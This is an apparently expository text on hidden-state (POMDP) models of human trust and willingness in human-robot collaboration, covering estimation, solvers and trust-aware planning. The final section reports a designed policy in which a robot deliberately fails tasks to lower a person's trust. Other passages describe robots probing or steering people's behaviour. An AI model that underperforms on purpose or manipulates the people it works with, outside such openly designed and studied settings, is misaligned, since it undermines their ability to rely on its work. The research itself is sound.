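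If the robot's reward depends only on visible things, such as tokens, two models with identical predictions lead to equally good plans. If the designer rewards the robot for keeping trust high, the reward depends on the hidden state, and the choice of model changes what the robot tries to achieve. In simulations by Shaw and colleagues, EM consistently settled on models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model correctly estimates how an action affects the hidden state.

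Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which a high likelihood does imply accurate parameters. Different mixtures of states must give different response probabilities, and the state after each action must still carry information about the state before it. The logging policy must give every action some chance after every response, and the chain must keep visiting all its states. Under these conditions, if an estimate's likelihood is close to that of the true model, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. This result applies to the global maximum of the likelihood, but it may not apply to a poor local optimum, whose likelihood may be too low.

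When there are more states than possible responses, a single response can't distinguish all the mixtures of states, so the log must contain action sequences that reveal the differences over several steps. Zhang and colleagues show that even then, the data needed grows exponentially with the number of states in the worst cases. This is a reason to be cautious about many-state models of people who can only answer yes or no.

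### Spectral methods

Spectral methods avoid the search for a peak. They start from a table with a row for each past and a column for each future, and each cell holds the probability of that combination. For the two-response records above, the table is:

| | Then help | Then no help |
|---|---|---|
| Help first | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| No help first | 0.21 | 0.24 |

If everyone were always in the same state, the first response would carry no information about the second and the rows would be proportional. The rows aren't proportional, so there are at least two states. Longer pasts and futures add rows and columns, but with two states every row is still a mixture of the same two patterns. Under suitable conditions, the number of independent patterns, called the rank, therefore equals the number of states. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, extracts the patterns.

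Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008) proved in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* that a spectral method learns the model efficiently if the states are distinct enough. The method uses only a singular value decomposition and matrix multiplication, so it needs no starting values and has no local optima. Some condition on the states is necessary because the general problem is computationally hard under cryptographic assumptions.

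The factorisation is enough to make predictions but does not by itself determine the transition probabilities, because many different pairs of factors reproduce the same table. Shaw and colleagues resolve most of this ambiguity by looking for a single change of coordinates that makes the matrices for all the observations diagonal, as they would be if each coordinate were a state. Their method cannot separate states with identical observations, and their two equivalent systems show that this limit is unavoidable.

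The basic spectral method is hard to apply to logs of people because it requires a logging policy that ignores the person's earlier responses, but an ordinary robot reacts to them. Short records also give a small table, and sampling noise can push the estimated probabilities outside 0 to 1. Using the spectral estimate as the starting point for Baum-Welch is a good compromise. Yang and colleagues report that this improves considerably on the spectral estimate alone.

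### How many states?

EM needs the number of states in advance, and comparing likelihoods on the training data can't determine it. A three-state model can always match a two-state one if its third state is a copy of H, so its highest likelihood can't be lower. It will usually be higher because the extra state can fit noise. If a three-state run ends with a lower likelihood, EM stopped at a local optimum.

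Two common criteria charge for the extra parameters. With k free parameters, n observations and a maximum log-likelihood ℓ, they are

AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

BIC = k log n − 2ℓ

and the analyst picks the model with the smallest value. With two robot actions and yes-or-no responses, a two-state model has 7 free parameters, a three-state model has 17 and a four-state model has 31. Under AIC, the third state must raise the log-likelihood by more than 10 to be worth including. BIC demands more, but how much more depends on what counts as an observation. For 100 people with five responses each, the threshold is 31 if n is the number of responses and 23 if n is the number of people.

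In simulations, AIC and BIC have had mixed success at finding the right number of states. In *Learning diffusion coefficients, kinetic parameters, and the number of underlying states* (2022), which simulated particles that switch between ways of diffusing, AIC found the right number in 81.5 per cent of cases and BIC in 83 per cent. In *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015), which simulated data from eight states, AIC was right nearly half the time and BIC chose far too few. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) adds that theorists have not fully established that BIC finds the right number even with unlimited data. A third criterion, ICL, favours states whose responses overlap little, and it too can choose too few. This preference is a drawback in models of people, because a trusting and a distrustful person often do the same thing.

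The alternative is to test each model on data held out from EM. This is difficult with one long record, because neighbouring observations are correlated. In studies with many participants, researchers can fit the model to some people and use it to predict the responses of the others. Holding out single rounds would be a weaker test, because the model would already have been fitted to the same person's other rounds.

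All these methods favour models that predict well, and a hidden state can improve prediction without corresponding to a psychological state. For example, if some people are always more helpful than others and the model doesn't include fixed differences between people, an extra state that people rarely leave can represent those differences.

### What the robot did while the data were collected

The log can only show the effects of actions the robot took, so EM leaves the transition table for any other action at its starting values.

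The robot must also have taken each action in each state, which is harder to arrange because nobody can see the state. In the toy model, people the robot always assists spend about 86 per cent of their rounds in H in the long run, so their data contain few examples of an assist in L. People it always ignores spend 80 per cent of their rounds in L but never receive an assist.

Suppose a study puts half its participants in each of these groups and fits one model to all of them. The log then contains nobody whom the robot first ignored and later rescued. The model still gives a probability that such a rescue works, and a robot trying to win back a partner it has ignored would rely on that probability. The estimate is possible only because the model treats L as the same state in both groups. Someone who refuses after a dozen rescues may differ from someone who refuses after being ignored a dozen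 times, and no record in this log could show the difference.

The remedy is to vary the actions at random within each person's record, so that every action has a nonzero probability after every response. The robot will then sometimes treat people worse than it could. The error bound of Zhang and colleagues grows as the smallest of these probabilities shrinks, so a little variation gives only a weak guarantee.

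In *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*, Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018) calculate that 73,777 samples of a given combination of state and action are enough to be 95 per cent sure that an estimated transition probability is within 0.01 of the truth. They also bound the reward lost by planning with the estimated model. For two states, five rounds and at most one point per round, guaranteeing a loss below half a point requires transition probabilities accurate to 0.005, or about 295,000 samples per combination. These are worst-case figures, and the ordinary formula for a proportion gives fewer than 10,000 samples for the first target. But all these figures assume that the states are known, and estimates are less precise when the states are hidden.

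### Standard errors

The curvature of the log-likelihood shows how precisely the data determine each parameter. At a sharp peak, a small change in a parameter makes the data much less probable, so the estimate is precise. To get standard errors, the analyst computes the second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the fitted values, reverses their signs to form the information matrix, inverts that matrix and takes the square roots of the inverse's diagonal. This is a separate step because EM doesn't compute the information matrix. It relies on a result cited by Yang and colleagues, that maximum-likelihood estimates for hidden Markov models are approximately normal in large samples under mild conditions.

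A designer can do the same calculation before collecting any data. For N people, the expected entry for parameters θᵢ and θⱼ is

Iᵢⱼ = N · Σ (∂P/∂θᵢ)(∂P/∂θⱼ) ÷ P

where the sum runs over all possible records and P is the probability of each. The table applies this to the toy model's chance of moving from L to H after an assist, which is 0.30, for 100 people whom the robot always assists.

| Information available | Standard error |
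|---|---|
| Three responses and the true states | 0.05 |
| Three responses, with the other four probabilities known | 0.07 |
| Three responses, with all five probabilities estimated | 0.14 |
| Two responses, with all five probabilities estimated | None: the matrix has no inverse |

With hidden states and three responses, a 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.57, so a rescue might almost never win over an unwilling person, or might do so more than half the time. Matching the precision of the first row would take about eight times as many people. The last row is the unidentifiable case described earlier. Allman and colleagues note that, under regularity conditions, the information matrix has an inverse exactly when the parameters are unique within a small neighbourhood. It is therefore a useful warning if the matrix has no inverse, or if the inverse has very large entries.

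The analyst can instead estimate standard errors with the bootstrap. This involves drawing people at random with replacement, keeping each person's data together, then refitting the model and aligning the state labels. The analyst repeats this a few hundred times and uses the standard deviation of the estimates as the standard error. The bootstrap is safer when a probability is close to 0 or 1, where the normal approximation can produce intervals that extend below 0 or above 1. Both methods assume the model's form is correct, so neither accounts for a wrong number of states.

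### Adding information from outside the log

If the log can't determine the model, researchers have to add information or estimate less from the data. *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) takes the second approach and treats the hidden variable as a fixed type. There are then no hidden transitions to estimate, and every action in a record is evidence about the same value.

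In their task, a person refinishes the surface of a box that an industrial robot holds in position. Fifteen people demonstrated it by choosing both their own actions and the robot's. A variant of EM then assigned each sequence of actions wholly to one type and re-estimated how often one action follows another within each type. It repeated these two steps until the assignments stopped changing. The researchers added types until another one no longer made the groups noticeably tighter, which gave four types. The types differed in which side the person wanted the box on and whether they wanted it tilted and lowered. A second algorithm inferred a reward function for each type from its demonstrations.

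Thirty-six other people then worked with the robot, and the analysis covers 30 of them. They rated it as more responsive with the learned rewards than with rewards an expert had written by hand. The task took 103 seconds on average with the learned rewards, 111 with the expert's and 107 when people directed the robot themselves, but these differences were not statistically significant. Directing the robot was faster from one of the four working positions and slower from two others. Clustering evidently found preferences that people recognised. It suits preferences about box position better than trust, which may change while the robot is still inferring the person's type.

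Zheng and colleagues use a Bayesian nonparametric model, which allows for unlimited states and uses the data to determine how many are needed. They made four recordings of a driver's hand and steering-wheel positions in a simulator while the driver turned, answered a phone and pressed buttons. Each recording could use its own selection from a shared pool of states. The method found six states, and a person then named them, which takes far less work than labelling every moment.

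This replaces a fixed number of states with a prior belief about how readily new states appear, so the modeller still influences the number. The six states are also patterns of movement, not states of mind. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated their transition estimates on samples from a distribution they had specified themselves, and did not estimate how drivers respond to a warning.

Labels add direct information about the hidden states and also identify which state is which. In *Semi-Supervised Learning of Decision-Making Models for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2019) study a robot that hands ingredients to a person making sandwiches. The hidden state is the cabinet or cooking area the person is heading for. The researchers labelled four of their 16 recorded sequences and supplied about ten rules, such as which destinations cannot follow one another and the minimum duration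 of an activity. Their system, AdaCoRL, fits a model to the data, labels and rules by sampling and constrained optimisation instead of EM.

In a study with nine people, the robot completed an average of 2.9 of three handovers with this model, 2.2 with a hand-crafted model, and 1.4 with a model that had labels for every sequence but no rules. The rules seem to have mattered more than the labels. In simulation, the robot completed 1.7 handovers using the partly labelled model with the rules and 1.4 without them. It also completed 1.4 using the fully labelled model. The rules were especially useful because the training data lacked some of the orders in which people might visit the cabinets.

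An observer can label a person's destination by watching where they go, but can't label trust that way, so a study of trust would need questionnaires, which have their own errors. Rules about trust are also harder to find, since none is as certain as "the cooking area comes after the cabinet".

The informative prior of Locatelli and colleagues uses softer knowledge, in rules of the form "if symptoms are high and the doctor treats, the next symptoms will be about this level". The algorithm checks how well each rule fits each pair of states and adds the result, with a small weight, to the fractional counts. In the smallest data set, this improved the transition probabilities and the estimated symptoms and test results in all three health states. With ten noisy records, the estimate improved clearly for critical patients and slightly for healthy ones, but became somewhat worse for sick ones.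 Because the algorithm recomputes the added counts from its current estimate in every round, they are not a fixed prior, and the proof that no round lowers the likelihood times the prior does not automatically apply.

In a second test, on the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, the algorithm learned a two-state model from expert rules alone. The result made clinical sense, but it could hardly have contradicted the experts, because the algorithm used no patient data. Prior assumptions can also determine part of a model fitted to real data. With the two-response records above, if the prior makes the alternative model more probable, that model will stay more probable however many people take part, because both models give the data the same probability.

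## How does a robot choose actions from a belief?

A robot can use a fitted model to predict how each action is likely to change the person, but to choose an action it must also weigh what it loses now against what it gains later. In an example from the toy model, the person is stuck and the robot's belief in high willingness (H) is 0.5. The robot loses 1 point if it rescues the person. It will get stuck itself later, and will then gain 4 points each time the person helps it. To keep the sums short, the example has willingness change only once, right after the robot's choice, and leaves out discounting.

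The chance of help at a later request is 0.64 after a rescue and 0.50 if the robot ignores the person, and the difference of 0.14 is worth 0.56 points per request. A rescue loses the robot 1 point, so it is worthwhile if two requests are coming, when it gains 1.12 points, but not if only one is. A myopic policy, which considers only the first request, never rescues anyone, because the gain is only 0.70 points even when the person is certainly unwilling.

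The choice also depends on the belief, since a person who is already willing has less room to improve. With two requests to come, the robot should assist when its belief in H is below about 0.71, and with three it should always assist. If the two requests come in the next two rounds and are discounted at γ = 0.9, the threshold drops to about 0.41, so a robot with a belief of 0.5 should leave the person stuck.

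*Real-time human progress estimation with online dynamic time warping for collaborative robotics* gives a robot the same two options, assisting the person or continuing its own task. The robot's state includes the progress of the work and the time each partner has spent idle. The state has no variable for goodwill, so the robot's decisions can't take into account that helping now may earn a favour later.

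### The Bellman equation over beliefs

In general the robot will act many times, and each response will change its belief before the next choice. Because the belief summarises everything relevant in the history, the planner can treat the belief itself as a state that the robot sees exactly. The value V(b) of a belief is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from it if it acts as well as possible. Lauri and colleagues give the equation that V must satisfy, named after Richard Bellman:

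V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o) V(b′) ]

R(b, a) is the immediate reward of action a, averaged over the states weighted by b. As before, P(o) is the probability of response o, and b′ is the updated belief. A belief-space policy picks the action that attains the maximum.

If the interaction has a fixed length, the planner works backwards. It finds the best action and its value for every belief in the last round, uses those values to do the same for the round before, and so on. If the interaction is open-ended, the planner repeats this step until V barely changes, which is called value iteration. If the last pass changed V by at most ε at every belief, the remaining error in V is at most γε ÷ (1 − γ), which is 9ε when γ is 0.9.

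No program can go through every belief, because even with two hidden states, the belief can be any number from 0 to 1.

### Alpha-vectors

A robot can avoid this problem when the number of rounds is finite. A complete plan is then a tree, with a first action, a second action for each possible response, and so on. With finitely many actions and responses, there are finitely many trees. *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, which explains the method for conservation problems, credits the idea to Smallwood and Sondik.

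Each tree has an expected reward α(s) if the person starts in state s. The list of these numbers is called an alpha-vector. If the robot is unsure of the state, the tree's expected reward is Σ b(s) α(s), which is a straight line when plotted against the belief in H. In the toy problem with two requests to come, only one choice remains, so there are two vectors.

| Plan | Value if willingness is low | Value if willingness is high |
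|---|---|---|
| Assist | 2.28 | 5.92 |
| Ignore | 1.88 | 6.08 |

The two lines cross at 0.71, the threshold found above. The robot takes whichever line is higher, so V is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it is made of straight pieces and can only bend upwards. Because V is convex, extra information about the person never lowers the expected reward if the model is right and getting the information carries no penalty.

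Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of trees grows so quickly with the number of rounds. With two actions and two responses, there are 2 alpha-vectors for the last round, 8 for two rounds, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. A solver can delete every vector that is not the best at any belief. This often removes most of them, but Lauri and colleagues still recommend exact methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states.

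### Approximate solvers

The simplest approximation replaces the continuous range of beliefs with a grid. *Homeostasis after injury*, which models an animal or person inferring whether an injury has healed, uses a grid with steps of 0.01 for a hidden state with two values. The program stores a value for each of the 101 grid points and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all of them. When an update leads to a belief between two points, it can interpolate between their values. This is adequate when the only hidden state is whether trust is high or low, but the same spacing needs 176,851 points for four hidden states and about 350 billion for the nine emotional states in the factory model of Yusuf and colleagues.

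Point-based solvers save work by computing values only at beliefs the robot might reach. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, in *SARSOP*, narrowed this to beliefs it might reach while acting optimally. If the robot should always rescue an unwilling partner, for example, it doesn't need a good plan for the beliefs it would hold after refusing to help many times in a row. The solver doesn't know the optimal policy in advance, so it keeps a lower and an upper bound on V and repeats three steps.

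1. It samples beliefs. Starting from the initial belief, it follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the response that contributes most to the gap between the bounds at the start. It continues from the resulting belief and goes deeper where it predicts that this will improve the lower bound at the start.
2. It performs a backup at chosen beliefs. For each action and response, it finds the existing alpha-vector that is best at the belief that would follow. It combines these into one new vector per action and keeps the best. The new vector is valid at every belief, so the work done at one point also improves the estimate at its neighbours.
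3. It prunes. If one action's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the solver discards the beliefs sampled below the worse action. It also discards alpha-vectors that others beat around all the remaining sampled beliefs.

In the toy problem, the lower bound could start from the plan "always ignore", which is worth 3.98 at a belief of 0.5. The upper bound could start at 4.18, the value the robot would expect if it could see the person's willingness before choosing. One backup adds the assist vector and raises the lower bound to 4.10, the true value. On larger problems, the solver can stop at any time and return the best policy so far and the remaining gap between the bounds.

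In one test problem, a robot follows an elderly person around at home so that it is nearby when they press a call button. The problem has 5,408 states, and SARSOP found a good policy in 16 minutes on a 2008 desktop computer, compared with 48 minutes for the leading alternative algorithm. On a pursuit problem with 870 states, SARSOP took six seconds to reach a reward that the other algorithm had not matched after two hours. The other algorithm was faster on one problem, in which the robot always knew its own position. This exception is relevant here because most models of people also have a large part that the robot can observe. Kurniawati and colleagues also explain that finding a near-optimal plan is computationally hard even when a few beliefs would represent all those that matter, but becomes easy once someone supplies those beliefs.

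Online solvers plan only for the robot's current belief, act, observe the response and plan again. Planning is still hard because there are so many possible futures. With 2 actions and 100 distinguishable responses per round, there are 320 billion possible sequences over five rounds. POMCP, one of the methods that Lauri and colleagues review, samples these sequences. It draws a possible state of the person from the belief, simulates an interaction, and averages the rewards that followed each action. Later simulations favour actions that have done well but still try those with few results. DESPOT instead fixes a set of random scenarios beforehand and considers only the responses that occur in them, so 500 scenarios would leave 16,000 branches at the fifth round. Both methods need only a simulator of the person. *How to be Helpful?* (Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati, 2022) used partially observable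 Monte Carlo planning for a robot that supports a human worker.

### Why QMDP never pays for information

QMDP is an approximation that takes less computation. It first solves the problem as if the robot could see the hidden state, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each state and action. It then averages each action's values over the belief and picks the action with the highest average. This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the current action.

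That calculation does not use the observation model. If two actions have the same effect on the state, QMDP picks the one with the higher immediate reward, regardless of what each reveals. In a standard example, there are two doors, one hiding a tiger (reward −100) and the other a treasure (reward +10). Listening has a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. If we add a "wait" action with a reward of 0, QMDP will wait for ever, because it assumes that waiting will also reveal where the tiger is. A full planner listens instead. After two matching answers, the probability that they are correct is 97 per cent, and opening the other door has an expected reward of 6.7.

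QMDP accounts for how actions change the hidden state, because Q includes the transition model. In the toy problem it makes exactly the right choice, assisting when the belief is below 0.71. So it can be good enough for a robot that wins goodwill by helping, if the person's ordinary behaviour reveals their willingness. It is a poor choice when the robot has to take particular actions to learn what the person is like.

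### Three motives for one action

The Bellman equation adds up everything an action achieves, but we can separate the parts. Let b̄ be the predicted belief after the action and before the response. The value of action a is

R(b, a) + γV(b) + γ[V(b̄) − V(b)] + γ[Σₒ P(o) V(b′) − V(b̄)]

The term R(b, a) is the immediate task gain. The first bracket is the gain from changing the person, and the second is the gain from learning about them. The remaining term, γV(b), is the same for every action. The second bracket can't be negative, because V is convex and b̄ is the average of the possible beliefs b′.

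Suppose the toy robot can make a small test request to learn about the person before deciding whether to assist. The request does not change the person's willingness, and the person answers it with the usual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2.

| Action at belief 0.5 | Task gain | Changing the person | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | −1 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Ignore | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |
| Test request first | Minus its price | 0 | +0.03 |

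Assisting and ignoring have no learning value here because no decision follows them. The test has value only because its result could change the decision, since the robot would ignore the person after a yes and assist after a no. At a starting belief of 0.3, the test has no value because the robot would assist after either answer. Even a yes would raise the belief only to 0.66.

### Probing people to learn about them

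Many planners for human-robot interaction reward the robot directly for learning about the person, because the full problem is too hard to solve. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the hidden state is whether another driver is attentive or distracted. The robot car receives a reward for reducing the entropy of its belief, a measure of uncertainty, plus a weighted reward for driving well and avoiding collisions. It predicts the driver's reaction using a reward function learned from demonstrations. To model a distracted driver, the researchers lowered that function's weight on avoiding collisions.

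The optimiser produced manoeuvres that engineers would otherwise write by hand. The car nudged into the other driver's lane, braked slightly in front of them or crept into an intersection. Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes attentively and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The car that probed in this way identified their state more accurately than one that only watched. In simulation, the watching car had sometimes confused attentive and distracted drivers. The collision term also made the probing car draw back when the driver seemed distracted.

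An entropy reward favours actions that reduce uncertainty, whether or not the robot can use the information. In the toy problem, the test request at a belief of 0.3 removes about a third of a bit of uncertainty on average. An entropy reward would therefore favour the request, although it cannot change what the robot does next. How often the robot probes people needlessly depends on the weights, which Sadigh and colleagues chose by experiment. They treated attentiveness as fixed and acknowledged that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. They did not test whether people accept being probed.

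Chen and colleagues address this last problem in their driving study. Their planner adds a bonus for actions expected to change the belief, multiplied by how often a careful human expert took that action in the same situation. Cutting in when the cars are very close gets almost no bonus, because the expert rarely did it. They prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal in all but a limited number of steps if the bonus is large enough and no action's multiplier is zero.

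In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers the person towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot has a set of plausible ways to pursue each candidate goal. It measures how much the predicted next actions differ between goals, and searches a few moves ahead for a path that combines progress with a large difference.

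Ghose and colleagues' main example is cooking, with 30 possible recipes and turns of one action each. If the person might be making salad or stew, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both recipes share. The person then has to put the kale in the bowl or the pan, which shows which dish they are making. Fetching the ingredients also helps with the cooking, whereas nudging into someone's lane only yields information. Ghose and colleagues report earlier and more accurate inference than with the baselines, which included the entropy approach. In a hide-and-seek game, the robot also caught the hider sooner than by exploring at random or by chasing whenever the hider was visible. The published algorithm minimises a weighted sum that includes the disagreement score, so anyone reimplementing it needs to make the weight on that score negative for the robot to seek disagreement.

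### Guiding people who are willing to adapt

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes the best-known planner built to change what people do. A person and a robot carry a table out of a room, and the table moves only if they both turn it the same way. The robot does better facing the door, because its sensor then has a clear view, but the person may prefer the other way round.

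In the bounded-memory adaptation model, the person follows one of two modes, one for each direction, and remembers only the last few steps. When the robot follows the other mode, the person switches to it with probability α, their adaptability. The robot can infer the modes from the actions, so only α is hidden, and the planner treats it as fixed at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With a memory of three steps, the model has 734 visible situations and 3,670 states in all, and the researchers solved it with SARSOP. The robot tries to change which mode the person follows, but it cannot make them more adaptable.

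Under the resulting policy, the robot starts by turning the table its own way, which pushes the person towards the better strategy and reveals whether they will adapt. If they keep resisting, the belief shifts towards low adaptability and the robot follows their strategy instead.

The researchers tested this online with 69 people, who clicked buttons and watched videos of the table. The table started slightly turned towards the worse direction to encourage people to choose it, and the researchers kept only those who chose it first. Fifty-seven per cent of the people who worked with the adaptive robot switched to its strategy, compared with 26 per cent of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never switched to the person's strategy, so everyone had to follow the robot's. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than this third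 robot (p = 0.048), but no more satisfying to work with.

Two follow-up experiments suggest that people were also learning about the robot. In the first, 43 people repeated the task after the robot's belief had been reset to its starting value. Those who had resisted now trusted the robot more, but only 13 per cent of them switched the second time. In the second, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway, where 79 per cent of those who had resisted with the table resisted again, but only half of those who had adapted adapted again. Several resisters said they expected the robot to give way because they had seen it do so before.

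When the robot yields, it teaches people that holding out works, but a planner with a fixed α cannot represent this and so ignores it when choosing actions. The omission is harmless when carrying a single table, but it would repeatedly cause problems for a household robot that meets the same people every day. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* reports the same advantage over one-way adaptation, with similar trust ratings, in table carrying, social navigation and shared autonomy.

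### Planning when the model may be wrong

A wrong model caused an earlier version of the table policy to misjudge people. In a pilot with 30 people, the researchers assumed a memory of one step. In 23 per cent of cases, the person and the robot switched direction at the same moment. When the person then went back to their original direction, the robot interpreted this as adaptation, because it had been going that way one step earlier. It therefore inferred that a stubborn person was flexible and went on insisting. Assuming a memory of three steps fixed the problem.

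Errors in the probabilities are harder to notice. In the toy example, the decision to assist at 0.5 is based on a 0.30 chance that a rescue wins over an unwilling person, and it is correct only if that chance exceeds about 0.26. The hypothetical data from 100 people put this chance between 0.03 and 0.57. The rescue loses 0.64 points at the bottom of this range and gains 0.88 at the top.

In *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming*, Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues (2024) choose a policy by testing candidates on many models consistent with the data. Their participants direct a firefighting robot for ten minutes while repairing and filling its water supply. A controller decides whether the robot drives itself or the person steers it, and whether alarms are on. The hidden state is whether the team is performing well.

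The data came from 18 earlier participants, whose controller had switched modes at random every ten seconds. Classifiers estimated performance, with some error, from heart rate, eye movements and key presses. The researchers used the classifiers' error rates as the observation model and estimated the transitions by expectation maximisation. From this model, they used SARSOP to compute six candidate policies with discount factors between 0.7 and 0.99. Lower values can help when a model comes from limited data, because the plan relies less on distant predictions. To choose among the candidates, the researchers drew 10,000 observation models consistent with the classifiers' errors, refitted the transitions for each, and simulated every candidate on all of them. The policy with a discount factor of 0.98 performed best.

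They tested it on 26 new people, who each played one mission under each of four controllers. The score was the number of fires put out.

| Controller | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 17.9 | 20.0 | 4 |
| Learned, ignoring uncertainty about the state | 22.7 | 22.5 | 6 |
| Learned, acting on the belief | 23.4 | 24.0 | 14 |
| Always automatic | 25.6 | 27.0 | 9 |

Both learned controllers beat random switching, but they did not differ from each other by a statistically significant amount. The controller that ignored uncertainty left the person in manual control throughout. The belief-based controller had the best worst case, though that is a single mission out of 26. Leaving the robot on automatic gave the highest average and needs no model of the person. Angelotti and colleagues exclude it from the comparison because it makes the task easier and because operators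 in critical missions need to stay in control. Keeping operators in control is a reasonable requirement, but it isn't part of the score that the planner maximised.

The method is also less cautious than its name suggests. It ranks policies by their median simulated score, which doesn't depend on how low the scores below it are. In the toy problem, ranking by the median model would still favour the rescue, but ranking by the worst tenth of models would favour ignoring the person. The sampled models also leave out part of the uncertainty, because each has only one estimate of the transitions, fitted to the same missions.

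Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot limits the damage from a wrong guess about the meal differently, by favouring actions that suit many recipes. This works as long as the person's recipe is on the robot's list. If it isn't, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the 30 listed recipes, and the robot may assign a high probability to one of them.

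## How is the effect on the person weighed against the task?

Solving the Bellman equation gives the best plan for whatever reward the designer specifies. In the rescue example, that reward counts only the robot's own points. With one request to come and a belief of 0.5, a rescue loses 0.44 points overall, so the robot leaves the person stuck. A designer who wants the robot to rescue the person anyway has to change the objective, either by rewarding the person's state directly or by setting a limit.

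| Design | What the robot maximises | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | E[Σ γᵗ R] | Leaves the person stuck |
| Weighted sum | E[Σ γᵗ (R + wG)] | Assists if w is above 2.2 |
| Constraint | E[Σ γᵗ R], subject to E[Σ γᵗ C] ≤ d | Assists as often as the limit requires |

E is the average over all possible outcomes, and R is the task reward. G is the reward for a good state in the person, here 1 point if they are highly willing after the robot's action, and w is its weight. Assisting instead of ignoring raises the probability of high willingness from 0.425 to 0.625. This adds 0.2w on average, which outweighs the net loss of 0.44 when w is above 2.2. In the last row, C is a cost, such as 1 point if the person is unwilling, and d is the most the designer allows.

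### When only the task counts

The reward for Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot depends only on the task. The robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves.

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
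| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trust earns nothing in this table. It matters because people who distrust the robot stop it from taking the glass, which forfeits 3 points. Chen and colleagues call their model a trust-POMDP. Trust is a hidden number θ from 1 to 7, and after an outcome e, such as "the robot dropped the can", it becomes

θ′ = αₑθ + βₑ + Gaussian noise

with separate values of α, β and the noise level for each outcome. The person's confidence that the robot will succeed with the next object is p = S(gθ + k), where S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and g and k depend on the object. The person lets the robot continue with probability

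S(p · reward for success + (1 − p) · reward for failure)

For the glass, a person who is 50 per cent confident lets the robot continue 5 per cent of the time, and one who is 90 per cent confident does so 86 per cent of the time. Under the published formula, the probability of letting the robot continue can reach 95 per cent for the glass but cannot exceed 73 per cent for a bottle, because a bottle earns at most 1 point. The formula therefore implies, implausibly, that a fully confident person would stop the robot more often at a bottle than at the glass.

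The data came from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and chose whether to step in. Chen and colleagues fitted the model by Bayesian sampling instead of EM because they had a noisy measure of trust from questionnaires after every object. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. In the fitted model, trust rises after successes and falls after failures, and it falls most when it was already high.

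Including trust improved the prediction of people's choices only slightly. The log-likelihood was −156.40 without trust and −153.37 with it. The model with trust has at least three more parameters, a slope g for each type of object. The gain of 3.03 is barely enough to justify them under AIC, and BIC would require a gain of about 8 if each person counts as one observation. This is only a rough check, because both criteria assume maximised likelihoods.

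Chen and colleagues then compared the trust-POMDP policy with a myopic one on new participants. The robot always succeeded in these experiments. Under the trust-POMDP policy, it cleared the bottles first and left the glass until it had built up trust. The myopic policy was based on a model in which people's trust never changes, so under it the robot started with the glass, the most valuable object.

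| | Online videos | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trust-POMDP and myopic policies | 101 and 100 | 10 and 10 |
| Difference in total reward | p = 0.006 | p = 0.004 |
| Size of the difference, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

The task and the person's trust hardly conflict here, because the robot eventually gets to every object. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Chen and colleagues used, leaving the glass until last lowers the total reward only from 7.9 to 7.8 if nobody steps in. A fixed rule of "easiest object first" would have given much the same order, but neither experiment included one. The results are therefore good evidence that the order matters, but not that the robot has to track each person's trust to find a good one.

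In the preprint of the paper, Chen and colleagues also report no significant difference in how average trust evolved under the better policy and the myopic one. They suggest this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones. People stopped the myopic robot more often, but when they let it take the glass at the start, its success had this larger effect. When the researchers refitted the model to allow for the effect of timing, using data from the 20 people who had met the real robot, the new policy moved the can second instead of fourth.

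### Failing on purpose

The aims conflict when trust is too high. Chen and colleagues assumed that the robot drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person ought to step in. A robot with the ordinary set of actions reaches for the glass first, because people are most likely to stop it before they have seen it do anything well.

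Chen and colleagues then let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The resulting policy starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person lets the robot take it, the robot infers that their trust is high and deliberately fails with all three bottles, so that the person will step in when it reaches for the glass. If the person stops it at the can, their trust is already low, so the robot doesn't need to fail deliberately. One sentence in the journal version swaps these two cases, but the rest of the paper describes them as above.

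With the lower bottle reward, three staged failures lose the robot at most 0.9 points, so they are worthwhile if together they raise the chance of an intervention at the glass by about 12 percentage points. They would have to raise it by about 38 percentage points under the original reward of 1 per bottle.

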